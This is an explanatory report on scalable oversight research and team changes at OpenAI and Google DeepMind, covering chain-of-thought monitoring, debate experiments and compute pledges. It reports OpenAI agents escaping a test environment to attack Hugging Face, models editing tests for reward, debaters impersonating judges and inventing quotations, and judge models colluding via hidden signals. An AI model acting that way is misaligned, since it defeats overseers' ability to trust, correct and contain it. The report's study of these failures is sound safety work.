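By the summer of 2026, Mia Glaese, a vice president of research, was head of alignment. Johannes Heidecke ran a separate organisation, safety systems. His work also covered model alignment, along with reward systems that score answers against written rules and tests for dangerous capabilities, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again*.

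In July 2026 OpenAI put its safety teams under Glaese, who became vice president of research and safety. Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI's Head of Safety Is Leaving the Company*, reported for WIRED that Mark Chen, the chief research officer, told staff about the change in a memo. Heidecke left, and Saachi Jain took over safety systems for the time being. In a statement quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization*, Chen said he wanted safety work to be part of developing the most advanced models, with "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models, products and launches.

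Critics replied that a safety team inside the research organisation is less independent, and so less able to delay or block a product. That is a serious objection for staff who decide whether a model is safe to release, because the executive they report to also has research to deliver. The objection is weaker for scalable oversight, because Glaese's alignment researchers were already inside the research organisation before the merger, and people developing a debate method have no power to stop a launch. They need compute and access to the training of new models, which a merger might well improve. The danger for them is that their manager now also answers for launch safety, which has deadlines, so research on supervising future models, which rarely has them, may be repeatedly postponed.

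In mid-August, after the merger, Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) cited a WIRED report that the teams overseeing alignment for the company's most powerful models were still going through a messy reorganisation. This came weeks after OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test had broken out of their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Axios also listed recent departures from safety and ethics posts. They included Heidecke, head of ethics Chloé Bakalar, and Sandhini Agarwal, who had previously led safety teams, but none of these three ran the technical alignment group.

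### Mission Alignment and Preparedness

Press reports of 2026 described two other teams as casualties of the same trend, and neither did scalable oversight.

OpenAI closed its Mission Alignment team early in the year. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reported that the company created the team in September 2024 to promote its stated mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. The team's seven employees moved to other teams, and its leader, Joshua Achiam, became "chief futurist". He had left that post by August. OpenAI called the team "a support function" that helped employees and the public understand the mission, according to Data Phoenix's *OpenAI names Josh Achiam its chief futurist*.

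OpenAI's Mission Alignment team consisted of seven people who explained the company's mission, and it did not continue the experiments of Burns and colleagues. The technical Alignment team, which develops methods for making AI follow human intent even in adversarial or high-stakes situations, was still advertising for researchers in mid-2026. The name "Mission Alignment" misled people. TechCrunch's *OpenAI disbands mission alignment team* explained the team's work by quoting a job posting for the technical team. The Next Web called Mission Alignment the successor to Superalignment, which would mean that OpenAI had closed its scalable oversight effort twice in two years.

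The Preparedness team assessed whether OpenAI's models could cause catastrophes, such as by helping someone make a biological weapon or carry out a major cyberattack. In August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July, and The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) relied on that account. OpenAI denied disbanding the team. It told The Next Web that it had strong research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks, and for AI self-improvement, all reporting to Jain. Engadget understood the only change to be that Dylan Scandinaro no longer headed the team (*OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team*, 2026).

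Nobody disputes that senior specialists now own the separate subjects. The two accounts disagree mostly about whether that arrangement still amounts to a team. The disagreement matters to anyone who wants to know who can stop a release, but it has little bearing on scalable oversight, because measuring how dangerous a model is does not supply the feedback used to train the next one. Scandinaro's new job, on the implications of AI that improves itself, is closer to scalable oversight, because people would most need help judging what AI systems produce when those systems are improving themselves.

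### What the alignment teams say they do

In 2026 OpenAI advertised for researchers on three teams within alignment. The advertisements describe how each team understands its task but give no headcount or compute figures.

Alignment Oversight is the closest in name to the old programme. In 2023, scalable oversight aimed to provide a training signal for tasks that people cannot judge, using AI systems to help evaluate other AI systems. OpenAI's job listing *Researcher, Alignment Oversight* describes techniques for "control, accountability, and alignment" as AI systems become more capable and act more on their own. The researcher will build systems that monitor an agent's actions, attack those systems to find weak points (red-teaming), and keep people able to intervene. The role also includes writing tests for misbehaviour such as doing more than the user asked, getting round restrictions,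 or acting covertly.

Part of the 2023 goal remains. The team asks how people can supervise, constrain and correct increasingly intelligent systems in the long run. It also trains future models on what its overseers find, while trying to keep the overseers effective and independent. Doing both is a hard research problem because a model trained on a monitor's verdicts may learn to hide bad behaviour, as Shah and colleagues cautioned.

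The problem has changed, though. If a coding agent deletes a folder that nobody asked it to touch, a person who sees this will usually know at once that it is wrong, but the agent takes thousands of actions a day and nobody can read them all. This is a shortage of human attention, the original sense of "scalable oversight". An action monitor helps much less with the Superalignment team's problem, which was a shortage of human skill, where a person could read every line of a research proposal and still not know whether it was any good.

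Alignment Oversight also works on a shorter timescale than Superalignment, which had four years. It plans research projects of three to six months, interspersed with short sprints to put systems into use, and each project is meant to directly improve the behaviour of future models. This ties the research closely to practice, as defenders of the 2024 merger wanted, but makes it harder to justify experiments that would be useful only with models nobody has built yet. The phrase "scalable oversight" appears once in the advertisement, in a list of useful experience alongside reinforcement learning and several other fields.

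The CoT Monitorability team uses the phrase more prominently. According to OpenAI's *Researcher, Alignment CoT Monitorability*, the team studies whether a model's written reasoning, or chain of thought (CoT), is monitorable enough "to support scalable oversight". Its monitors are already used on the company's largest reinforcement learning runs, in which a model improves by trial and error on tasks that a program or another model scores. Researchers use what the monitors find to fix the scoring and the training tasks, but do not train the model directly against the monitor.

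Google DeepMind treats monitoring and scalable oversight as separate, as Shah and colleagues explained, so OpenAI's usage is looser. Monitoring can still help with oversight. Suppose a model learns to pass a programming exercise by editing the test that checks its code. A monitor reads the plan in the model's reasoning and flags it. Engineers then lock the test so that only a working program earns the reward, which makes the feedback on that exercise reliable again. Nobody has penalised the model for thinking about cheating, so it has no reason to stop writing such thoughts down. The method improves the training signal wherever people can recognise the fault once a monitor points to it. It does not help when the model honestly reaches a wrong conclusion that its overseers also find convincing, because the reasoning contains nothing to flag.

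The Alignment Science team works on getting models to understand what users want, act on it faithfully, check their own work and admit its limits. OpenAI's *Researcher, Alignment Science* highlights research on "confessions", in which a model finishes its answer and then reports honestly where it fell short, for example by making something up or exploiting a flaw in how it was scored. Of the work in the three advertisements, this is perhaps the closest to scalable oversight in Google DeepMind's sense, which aims at the judgement of a person who knew all the AI's reasons for its output, because a truthful confession gives the judge information that only the model had. Whether confessions are truthful on tasks that nobody can check depends on how the training generalises, as it did for weak-to-strong training.

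In late 2025 the alignment researchers also started a blog, which lets them publish smaller results without waiting for a full paper. *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025), one of OpenAI's larger publications from the same period, presents a set of tests for how well an observer can detect a model's behaviour from its reasoning. The researchers examined how this changes with longer reasoning, more reinforcement learning and more initial training on text. OpenAI reported that reading the reasoning can be far more effective than watching only actions and outputs. A year and a half after the Superalignment team closed, the company was still publishing alignment research, much of it about monitoring.

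### The "primary bet" and its weakening

Jakub Pachocki, who replaced Sutskever as chief scientist, confirmed the priority on 6 September 2026. He begins *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026) by admitting that nobody has a satisfactory theory of how models generalise, and that nobody is likely to develop one soon without help from more powerful AI. Developers therefore cannot prove in advance that a training method will keep a model well behaved in unfamiliar situations, so they have to check. He writes that, for now, the ability to test alignment methods is arguably more important than the methods themselves, and that chain-of-thought monitoring has been OpenAI's "primary bet" for testing them.

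The bet depends on developers rewarding only the result and never judging the reasoning. Much of a modern model's ability comes from reasoning in words. If that reasoning is never judged, the model gains nothing directly from keeping a bad intention out of it, so the text stays informative. When OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1-preview, in 2024, it hid the reasoning from users. Pachocki writes that this was mainly to protect the reasoning from pressure to look presentable, and secondarily to prevent competitors from training their own models on it. He adds that a bad tendency that needs no reasoning will not show up in the text.

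OpenAI's tests now indicate that this tool is becoming less reliable, and Pachocki gives three causes. Each undermines a different part of the argument.

- Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people, messages to other AIs and the use of tools. Developers have to supervise many of those exchanges, so it is harder to leave the reasoning alone.
- Models are getting better at reasoning about their own reasoning and at manipulating it. What they write is then weaker evidence of what they are doing.
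- Models have become much more capable without writing any reasoning at all, so more of what they can do never passes through the text.

Pachocki thinks these problems may be solvable. He hopes to learn more about how different training objectives interact, and to combine chain-of-thought monitoring with monitors that read a model's internal activity directly. He includes confessions in this approach. Still, he expects general progress in AI to depend increasingly on how much developers trust their monitoring.

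A few weeks later OpenAI dismissed two of the people working on this, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had joined the company to work on chain-of-thought monitorability and had helped look for the root cause of its decline in the company's newest models, the Astra class. Balesni had worked on monitorability and alignment tests. OpenAI also dismissed Jasmine Wang, who co-led its programme on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a given use. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, the three told the company's safety committees that the firings had made former colleagues afraid to raise concerns or work with outside experts.

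According to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), the three said OpenAI had used pretexts to punish them for speaking out on safety or working with outside researchers. The company said it had fired them for mishandling sensitive information and had not abandoned its safety commitments. Outsiders cannot tell from these statements who is right about the motive. Whatever the motive, OpenAI lost two specialists in its main method of checking models within about a month of its chief scientist warning that the method was failing.

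Pachocki does not mention scalable oversight, debate or weak-to-strong training in the essay. He comes close to the underlying problem when he remarks that current training improves easily measured abilities faster than those that are hard to quantify, but he raises this as a reason why AI progress is hard to interpret. Chain-of-thought monitoring does not replace scalable oversight, because it can reveal that a model is cheating but not whether an honest piece of research has reached the right answer. Bowkis and colleagues describe this difficulty for AI systems that do alignment research.

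### An automated researcher by March 2028

That difficulty matters at OpenAI because the company still plans to have AI do the research. In 2023 it wanted a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher. In the autumn of 2025 it announced a broader goal of a system with the abilities of a research intern by September 2026 and a fully autonomous AI researcher by March 2028. The Decoder's *OpenAI targets full-scale autonomous AI researcher by early 2028* attributed this roadmap to Pachocki. Altman said then that the company might totally fail to meet the goal. He also summarised its safety strategy as five layers: value alignment, goal alignment, reliability, adversarial robustness and system safety. Scalable oversight was not one of them, though it could serve several. He called faithful chains of thought a promising but somewhat fragile tool.

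OpenAI has kept the March 2028 date but changed its description of the goal. In *Built for broad benefit*, published in June, Altman and Pachocki (2026) named an automated AI researcher as the first of three company goals. They believed that by March 2028 AI systems might be doing "a significant fraction" of OpenAI's research alongside its staff. In September the company described the goal as a system that works under human supervision on both deep learning and alignment. OpenAI could meet the June target and still miss the original one, because a fully autonomous researcher would be a much greater achievement than AI systems that share the work with people.

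The September description comes from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on the same day as Pachocki's essay. OpenAI had reached its research-intern goal on time, where an intern means a system to which people can hand clearly specified pieces of research, some of them big enough to occupy an experienced researcher for several days. By mid-August, agents were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every workday of the research staff. The median researcher used more than $600 worth of AI a day at the company's public prices, and the heaviest tenth used more than $7,000 each.

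Leike had expected the whole industry to automate engineering, and OpenAI has reported rapid growth in that automation. His team was meant to automate the judgements specific to alignment. People still choose the priorities and decide which results to pursue, and high-level planning is a minimal share of what agents write. More than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention.

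OpenAI used an AI classifier to estimate how often agents succeeded at tasks researchers had given them. Its graph left out tasks for which the classifier could not find a definite outcome, which is a sensible way to avoid guessing. Success rates generally rose between January and July at several levels of difficulty, but this is evidence only about tasks whose outcomes can be judged. The measure is most likely to miss the hard-to-judge tasks, on which an automated alignment researcher would have to be trustworthy.

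The Superalignment team was meant to find a reliable way to train an automated alignment researcher and then build one. OpenAI now intends to build a general automated AI researcher, which "can also be an automated safety or alignment researcher". Leike had told Filan that alignment would gain more from automation than capability work because it was the smaller field. Under the current plan one system does both, so the balance between them depends on how OpenAI allocates the system's time and compute. Pachocki says OpenAI could make its models better at mathematics with more effort but is not making that effort because it considers automated AI research and automated alignment research more urgent.

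Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, found a circular argument in an essay by Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, because it answers the dangers of powerful AI with more powerful AI. Pachocki writes that the strongest reason to keep training much smarter models quickly is the need to build defences against other AI. He also writes that no lab has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer, and that he hopes voluntary slowdowns will become common.

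Pachocki has a partial reply. He wants labs to strengthen alignment as AI improves and to slow down together when confidence falls short, with outside bodies enforcing shared safety standards. The policy is coherent, but it relies on labs being able to tell when their confidence is justified, and he says the tool he names for this is becoming less reliable. OpenAI concedes that it does "not yet know how to safely get all the way" to AI that improves itself and remains aligned. It did not know how to align a superintelligence in 2023 either, but it then had a team whose job was to work out how people could judge the automated researcher's output. In 2026 the nearest equivalent is spread over several teams that spend much of their effort on catching misbehaviour.

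### A different twenty per cent

In August 2026 OpenAI published another figure of 20%, which does not represent progress on the 2023 pledge. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how the company expanded the monitoring of its own models after the Hugging Face attack. Small detectors inspect a model's internal activity at every step as it generates text. They pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which use more compute to examine the model's actions, its available reasoning and the whole sequence of events for signs of data theft, unauthorised access or attempts to defeat safeguards. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes. If staff cannot show within a further 30 minutes that an alert about a critical security boundary is false, they are expected to pause the activity.

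OpenAI estimated that the monitoring uses roughly 20% as much compute as the inference it monitors (running a model, as opposed to adjusting it), with wide variation between workloads. The amount of compute therefore rises and falls with use, whereas the 2023 pledge was a fixed quantity.

Monitoring could take far more or far less compute than OpenAI pledged to superalignment, as the invented company from the earlier compute example shows. August 2026 falls in the fourth year of the pledge, when that company has 2,700 units of compute and, on the most generous reading, owes superalignment 20 of them. If a tenth of its compute went on monitored inference, monitoring would take 20% of 270 units, or 54, well over twice the pledged amount. If only a hundredth did, monitoring would take 5.4 units, about a quarter of the pledged amount. Nobody can convert one figure into the other without knowing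 how much inference OpenAI monitors.

Even with that number, the pledge and the monitoring would cover different work. The pledge was for research into an unsolved problem. Monitoring is a running cost, and a company could spend heavily on it without learning anything about how to judge work that people cannot check. OpenAI might still count monitoring towards the pledge, since it told US senators in 2024 that it had always meant the 20% for safety work across the company. The August document makes no such link.

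OpenAI said in August that it was continuing to "invest aggressively" in alignment research. It did not say what share of its compute goes to that research, and neither the September documents nor the June plan gives a figure. OpenAI has also contributed to a British government fund for outside researchers, which is separate from what its own teams receive. When the company had to move its work into more secure computing environments, it moved safety and alignment work first, which is a small sign of priority.

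OpenAI's data from the same weeks suggest why a general intention to invest may not be enough. On 7 August it restricted work on Astra after early evidence that the model might have critical hacking abilities. Over the following week, the chips allocated to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59.2%, while the allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the drop. OpenAI concluded that compute freed by a safety restriction "will naturally be channeled into alternative uses", and that discussions of the pace of AI should cover where that compute goes. The company did not say how much of the freed compute went to alignment.

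## How much does Google DeepMind's safety plan rest on amplified oversight?

Google DeepMind published its safety plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, in April 2025. In it, Shah and colleagues treat automated alignment research, the centre of OpenAI's 2023 plan, as a way to speed up the work rather than its main aim. To train a system to behave well, a lab needs a training signal that distinguishes good behaviour from bad. Shah and colleagues expect amplified oversight, the company's name for scalable oversight, to provide that signal once a system outperforms the people overseeing it. The plan therefore depends heavily on amplified oversight for future systems. It depends on amplified oversight far less for the models Google runs today, and the group behind the plan now spends a growing share of its effort on those models.

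Rohin Shah leads this group, the AGI Safety and Alignment team. The plan defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system that matches the top 1% of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks.

### From a bet to a line of defence

In their 2024 review, Shah and colleagues described the group's three big bets: amplified oversight would supply the right signal for training, frontier safety would test whether models were capable of causing a catastrophe, and interpretability might help with both. Shah and colleagues doubted that amplified oversight would be enough even if it worked perfectly, because a model could behave well in every situation its overseers had judged and badly in a new one. They also acknowledged that the three bets did not necessarily amount to a systematic way of dealing with risk, and said they were revising their overall approach.

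Google DeepMind's 2025 plan separates two ways that training can produce a misaligned model. In specification gaming, the reward is faulty. A model rewarded for passing weak tests may learn to write code that passes them and does nothing else. In goal misgeneralisation, the reward is correct, but the model learns a different goal that happens to match it during training. A model correctly rewarded for obeying a company's managers might learn to obey anyone who sounds senior, and the error would stay hidden until an outsider who sounded senior gave it an instruction. Amplified oversight addresses only specification gaming. The plan relies on other methods for goal misgeneralisation, mostly training on a wider range of situations.

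### What the plan asks of amplified oversight

The plan starts from an ideal case in which overseers know everything an AI system "knew" when it produced its outputs and always judge those outputs correctly, so they can rule out misalignment. Nobody can do this for everything a system does, so amplified oversight aims for the same quality of judgement on one output at a time. Shah and colleagues give the example of an AI that writes legal contracts several thousand pages long. Even expert lawyers would need a very long time to check one, but if a second AI points to a few lines that defeat the client's purpose, a person can quickly judge whether it is right.

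The choice of technique depends on how hard the output is to judge. Developers need no amplified oversight where a program can check the answer, and RLHF is enough where people can recognise a good answer. For harder outputs, developers would use AI critics and then debate. The human judge's task gets smaller at each stage, but the plan relies on the assumption that somebody can eventually break every hard question down into questions that people answer correctly.

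Shah and colleagues discuss several ways debate could fail. A dishonest debater might contradict itself across two lines of argument, knowing that the judge will see only one of them. One proposed remedy is cross-examination, which lets the opponent question the debater after the debater's memory of the current debate has been erased. The debater then cannot fit its answer to the argument in progress, and the judge penalises any contradiction.

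Human judges are another weak point. People may prefer answers that are longer or that agree with their own opinions, even when the question is simple. The plan suggests modelling such biases and correcting for them, which would require knowing what unbiased people would have said.

The hardest case for amplified oversight may be a good decision that nobody can explain. An AI might choose well because of patterns in a huge amount of data that can't be described briefly in words. Debate relies on putting reasons into words, so it could lead a judge to reject the better answer. Shah and colleagues say that amplified oversight should be able to account for such reasons but do not propose how.

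Despite these problems, the group planned to "focus our work most heavily on debate". Researchers could study its mathematics before superhuman AI existed, and language models had become good enough to test it. Shah and colleagues were also more hopeful about improving the training signal than about controlling how a model generalises from a poor one. OpenAI's Superalignment team had taken the second approach in its first paper, on weak-to-strong training.

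Even if debate works, it will take too many resources to run on everything a model does. The plan therefore adds AI judges that need fewer resources, which approximate debate's judgements and refer difficult cases to it. These judges have to catch rare failures, such as a model that behaves well in training but changes once it has good evidence that it is in real use. Developers would also search for unusual inputs that cause bad behaviour, and train on those.

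A judge model that uses little compute might itself be misaligned and ignore another model's bad behaviour. The simplest precaution is to use the previous, already aligned generation of AI as the judge. Developers can also plant examples of bad behaviour and check whether the judge reports them. A judge protecting another model would have to stay silent almost every time, since reporting even half the cases would probably expose the model. Rewording the model's output before the judge reads it makes it harder for the two to exchange hidden signals.

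If all of this fails, the second line of defence should limit the damage through access controls, isolated computing environments and monitoring. Much of this would work without amplified oversight. An agent without permission to copy its own weights cannot easily do so, however poor its training signal was. But other parts of the plan would fail together. If debate rewarded persuasive mistakes, the low-compute judges that learn from it would pick up the same mistakes, and so might the monitors that send their hardest cases to debate.

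The plan also describes several kinds of safety case. Amplified oversight matters most to the argument from incentives, that a model pursues the intended goal because its training rewarded that goal. Developers can already argue that a model is too weak to cause severe harm (inability) or that they would catch and stop a harmful action (control). Shah told the podcaster Rob Wiblin in December 2025 that, in the medium term, the company would probably use control-style arguments to argue that Gemini was safe from misalignment. On that view, amplified oversight will become essential later, when systems are too capable for control arguments to be convincing.

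### The change of emphasis in 2026

The July 2026 review reflects this order of priorities. Shah and Farquhar describe the group as "fully in the midgame" and more focused on getting its work into production. The review lists amplified oversight as one of seven research areas, and its highlights are research on chains of thought, the company's framework for severe risks, and technical planning. If models stop reasoning in readable text, the group expects to rely next on control, meaning safeguards that work even if the model is misaligned.

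The group's hiring has moved in the same direction. In 2025 Google DeepMind said the group's work had two themes, and gave amplified oversight as the first example of one of them. A 2026 advertisement, Google DeepMind's *Research Engineer, AGI Safety and Alignment*, lists it last of five hiring priorities, after deep alignment (work on the character of current Gemini models), stress testing, interpretability and agent control. The order may not be significant, and the company was still hiring for the work.

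Farquhar and Shah (2026) are more explicit in *We're hiring! (July 2026)*. They expect the group to spend a growing fraction of its effort putting research into practice, mainly through deep alignment and control, and they expect safety to depend on the control measures in the near future. They also plan to keep investing in amplified oversight, because alignment is "the only potentially scalable approach that we know of". They give debate as an example of the group's interest in much more capable systems, and concede that this interest has probably made the group late to some opportunities with current ones. That would be a good reason to move people towards work on current models, whatever the results on debate.

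### Weak judges and strong debaters

Results published by 2024 gave the group some reason to be cautious about debate. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) used models in place of both the future AI and its human overseer. Two copies of Gemini Pro 1.5 argued for opposite answers to a two-choice question over three rounds, and then a judge model chose an answer. The four judges ranged from Gemma 7B, a small open model, to Gemini Pro 1.5. The experiment covered nine sets of 128 questions and took about five million model calls.

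In three of the sets, the debaters could read an article that the judge could not see, and a tool checked the accuracy of the passages they quoted. In the rest, which included science, logic and mathematics, everyone had the same information, but the judge was less capable than the debaters. The researchers compared debate with letting the judge answer alone and with "consultancy", in which a single AI argues for a randomly chosen answer that is wrong half the time.

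Debate beat consultancy on every type of question, but it did not always beat the judge answering alone. When the debaters could see an article that the judge could not, debate helped every judge except Gemma 7B. Giving the judge the article helped more, although theory suggests that debate should do about as well. On text questions with no hidden article, whether debate helped depended on the judge.

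| Judge | Debate compared with the judge answering alone |
|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | Worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Better (p = 0.037) |
| Gemini Pro 1.0 | No significant difference (p = 0.1) |
| Gemini Pro 1.5 | Worse |

The p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if debate had no effect. Kenton and colleagues think Gemma 7B was too weak to follow the arguments, while Gemini Pro 1.5 was as able as the debaters and so could not represent a weaker overseer. That leaves the two judges of intermediate ability, for which debate brought a small benefit or none.

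The researchers also looked at cases closer to what would happen in training, in which the AI argued for the answer it would itself have chosen. On these text questions, that answer was right 84% of the time. A judge that always agreed with the AI would be equally accurate, but it would never catch a mistake, and training on its verdicts would reward every wrong answer. Judges in consultancy behaved much like this, and the AI convinced them about equally often whether it was right or wrong. With an opponent arguing back, judges were slightly less accurate when the AI was right and much more accurate when it was wrong. This result is more encouraging than the table because an overseer needs to catch errors.

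Kenton and colleagues suspect that the judges' training had taught them to answer questions directly and given them little practice at weighing arguments. Telling the judges to reason step by step before deciding made no difference or made them worse, perhaps because they then trusted their own reasoning over the debaters', which was better. The 2024 review similarly concluded that the arguments seemed quite good but the judging was poor. The group planned to train better judges and then train the debaters.

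The experiment could not show whether debate works as a training method, because the researchers never trained the debaters to win. They also used no human judges, and the debaters' earlier honesty training may have handicapped whichever one had to defend a falsehood. Still, stronger debaters raised the judges' accuracy only slightly, and debate has to do better than that to keep up with improving AI.

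### A lie hidden among a hundred claims

The theory of debate has a weakness, the obfuscated arguments problem, that better judges would not fix. In the example of counting primes, Bob can win because he can work out which half of Alice's total is false. Suppose instead that Alice claims a program is safe, and bases this on a hundred technical claims, each too hard for either AI to settle. One of them is false. Bob has seen the program fail, so he knows that one of the claims is wrong, but not which. If he picks one at random, he will attack a true claim, and lose, 99% of the time. To the judge, an honest Alice with a safe program and a hundred true claims would look the same.

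*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) reports that such arguments have also appeared in experiments without anyone designing them. An earlier protocol from the same line of research avoided the problem by making the debaters write out their whole argument in a form that people could check. For a large change to a program, this would mean documenting why every piece of the code works. That protocol gives up the main attraction of debate, that the judge needs to see only a small part of the argument.

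Prover-estimator debate keeps that attraction by changing Bob's job. Alice, the prover, still breaks her conclusion into smaller claims. Bob, the estimator, now gives a probability that each claim is true instead of having to find the false one. Alice must then choose one of his probabilities and say whether it is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that claim alone.

In the example, Bob can assign each claim a 99% probability. Alice cannot refute these estimates, because only the false claim would show that he is badly wrong, and she made the claims too obscure to find it herself. If the claims were independent, the chance that all hundred were true would be 0.99^100, or about 37%, so Alice has not established that the program is safe.

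Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest Bob can win on average against a dishonest Alice using a similar amount of computation. They also prove that an honest Alice can always win if she can break the question into parts she can solve and her argument is stable. An argument is stable if small changes in the probabilities of its parts do not greatly change the probability of its conclusion.

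A chain of a hundred claims that must all be true is not stable. An honest Alice with such a chain would lose too, because Bob's 99% would be only one point off for each claim. She needs an argument that still holds if some of its claims are false. If the program were safe as long as any ninety of the hundred claims held, her conclusion would be almost certain even by Bob's figures. Brown-Cohen and colleagues compare this to software tests, where no single test proves that a program works but good coverage can make it very likely.

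The protocol therefore errs on the side of caution by rejecting true conclusions that only fragile arguments support. How much this limits the protocol depends on how many important questions have sturdy arguments, which nobody knows. An argument that the next AI system is safe might well be a long chain, which could make it fragile. An earlier version of the proof defined stability wrongly, which left an error in the main theorem. Three of the co-authors, Chen, Li and Xun, found and corrected the error, and the July 2026 version contains the new definition.

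Even a correct proof of this kind shows only that an honest debater could win, not that training would produce one. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (November 2026) makes this objection to the original PSPACE argument. It argues that a judge's ability to certify answers to very hard problems does not show that a lab can teach a model to solve them, so research on scalable oversight should concentrate on learning.

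### Training the debaters

In August 2026, a month after the review described the debate experiments as unpublished, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues published some of the results in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. They trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on hard mathematics problems using reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), in which an AI judge's verdict serves as the reward. The judge was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a smaller model that they left unchanged throughout. They used the correct answers only to measure the results, except in one comparison run that trained directly on those answers to set a ceiling for performance.

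In the ordinary version, the model played "Alice" and wrote a solution, and the judge decided whether it was right. In the debate version, the same model also played "Bob", who wrote a short critique before the judge decided. The judge voted eight times on each solution, so if six votes went to Alice, she received a reward of 0.75 and Bob received 0.25.

Without a critic, Alice soon learned to fool the judge (reward hacking) by adding comments to her solutions that impersonated the judge or Bob. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of her solutions did this. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. Alice's rewards kept rising while her accuracy fell. With Bob as the critic, the judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer and Alice's accuracy held up.

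At its best point, the debate-trained model solved 74.7% of new problems, compared with 72.6% for the model trained by the judge alone, without a critic, and 77.3% for the model trained on correct answers. Kenton and colleagues report that debate recovered 45% of the performance gap, measured from the judge-only model's score. This figure is not comparable with the scores from weak-to-strong training, because Burns and colleagues measured from the weak supervisor's own score. In Kenton and colleagues' experiment, that score was 66.7%, so the performance gap recovered (PGR) would be about 0.56 with the judge alone and about 0.76 with debate.

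The stable accuracy matters more than the extra two points. On a task with no answer key, a lab can't tell when a model's accuracy has peaked, so it would have to guess when to stop. Burns and colleagues had the same difficulty with ChatGPT preferences.

Bob was nearly as much of a problem as Alice. In early runs with no length limit, he wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time because the judge favoured long answers. Kenton and colleagues think debate training by default teaches debaters to fool the judge unless developers restrict them. They limited critiques to between 50 and 150 words, which kept the game balanced but left Bob little room to explain a subtle mistake. They also instructed Bob to confirm correct solutions, but he learned to attack them anyway because he received more reward whenever Alice lost.

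In another experiment, the researchers weakened the judge by stopping it from reasoning before it answered and limiting it to fewer than fifty words. Bob then bluffed, often inventing quotations from Alice's solution. When Alice could reply, her accuracy returned almost to its level with the normal judge and one critique, although she too resorted to capital letters and accusations. Irving and colleagues had hoped that honesty would be the winning strategy in debate. These debaters were often dishonest, but the solutions improved anyway, probably because a correct solution was harder to attack. The result supports using debate to improve answers, but it is much weaker evidence that debate would help a person understand a question.

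Other research from 2026 is mixed. Wells and colleagues ran a similar experiment in which accuracy rose but the critic increasingly misled the judge with spurious objections. Kenton and colleagues attribute the difference partly to Wells's team using easier problems, which its model could mostly solve before training. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal studied debate without training. According to Kenton and colleagues, the study found that debate helped only when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones.

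The August experiment is the best published evidence for debate so far, but it covers only problems with a single correct numerical answer. It does not show that debate works on hard-to-judge tasks, where the group's plan depends on it most. Kenton and colleagues call such tasks an important next step.

Debate is meant to make the judge harder to fool, whereas *MONA* (2025), short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", describes a way to change the model's incentives. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a reward at the end of a task also reinforces the steps that led to it. A coding agent might therefore learn to write an easy test first so that poor code will pass it later. Under MONA, each step earns only its immediate reward plus an overseer's estimate of how much it will help later. The later success adds nothing to the reward for writing the easy test, so the agent has no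 incentive to learn multi-step tricks that the overseer does not understand. It can still plan ahead, but only in ways the overseer recognises as useful. It can also fool the overseer about a single step, so MONA still needs a good judge, although it makes the judge's task easier.

### Plans without promises

Google DeepMind never promised amplified oversight a share of its compute, so it has no equivalent of OpenAI's 20% pledge. Shah, speaking for himself and not for Google, said on the 80,000 Hours podcast in December 2025 that companies should generally avoid such promises because the best course changes as research progresses. A few years ago, many researchers wanted to add more writing about alignment to the text models learn from, to make them better at alignment research. Many would now remove it, because it might teach a model how to act like a malicious AI or get around safeguards.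 Shah's argument is that a company that had committed to adding it would now be doing harm.

His other reason is that a promise in a blog post does not bind anyone. He pointed to Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing the risks of more capable models. The first version made many commitments that later versions weakened. He called Google "very paranoid about commitments" and trusts its statements more for that reason.

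Wiblin replied that outsiders who don't trust a company cannot campaign for it to do the right thing "whatever that turns out to be" and need to ask for something specific, such as access for qualified auditors. Shah thought this kind of commitment was better but could still backfire, for instance if an auditor failed to protect information about weapons. He preferred independent evaluators with enough time and access to learn the details, but was unsure whether this was politically feasible. Failing that, he suggested detailed public scorecards such as AI Lab Watch, which one person ran part-time.

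OpenAI's pledge supports Shah's claim that promises do not bind, but it was useful to outsiders. Senators could ask what had happened to the 20%, which nobody can ask Google DeepMind, and Kahn's sources could say how far short the team had fallen. Shah's example about training data is also an argument against promising a particular method. A promise to spend a certain amount on supervising superhuman systems would still have made sense after that change of opinion, because the company could have moved the money from one method to another.

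The group made no formal commitment but has largely done what it said it would. In 2024 it planned to train debaters using debate, in 2025 it chose debate as its main method, and in 2026 it published the experiment. Judged by follow-through, Google DeepMind's modest statement has been more reliable than OpenAI's ambitious one.

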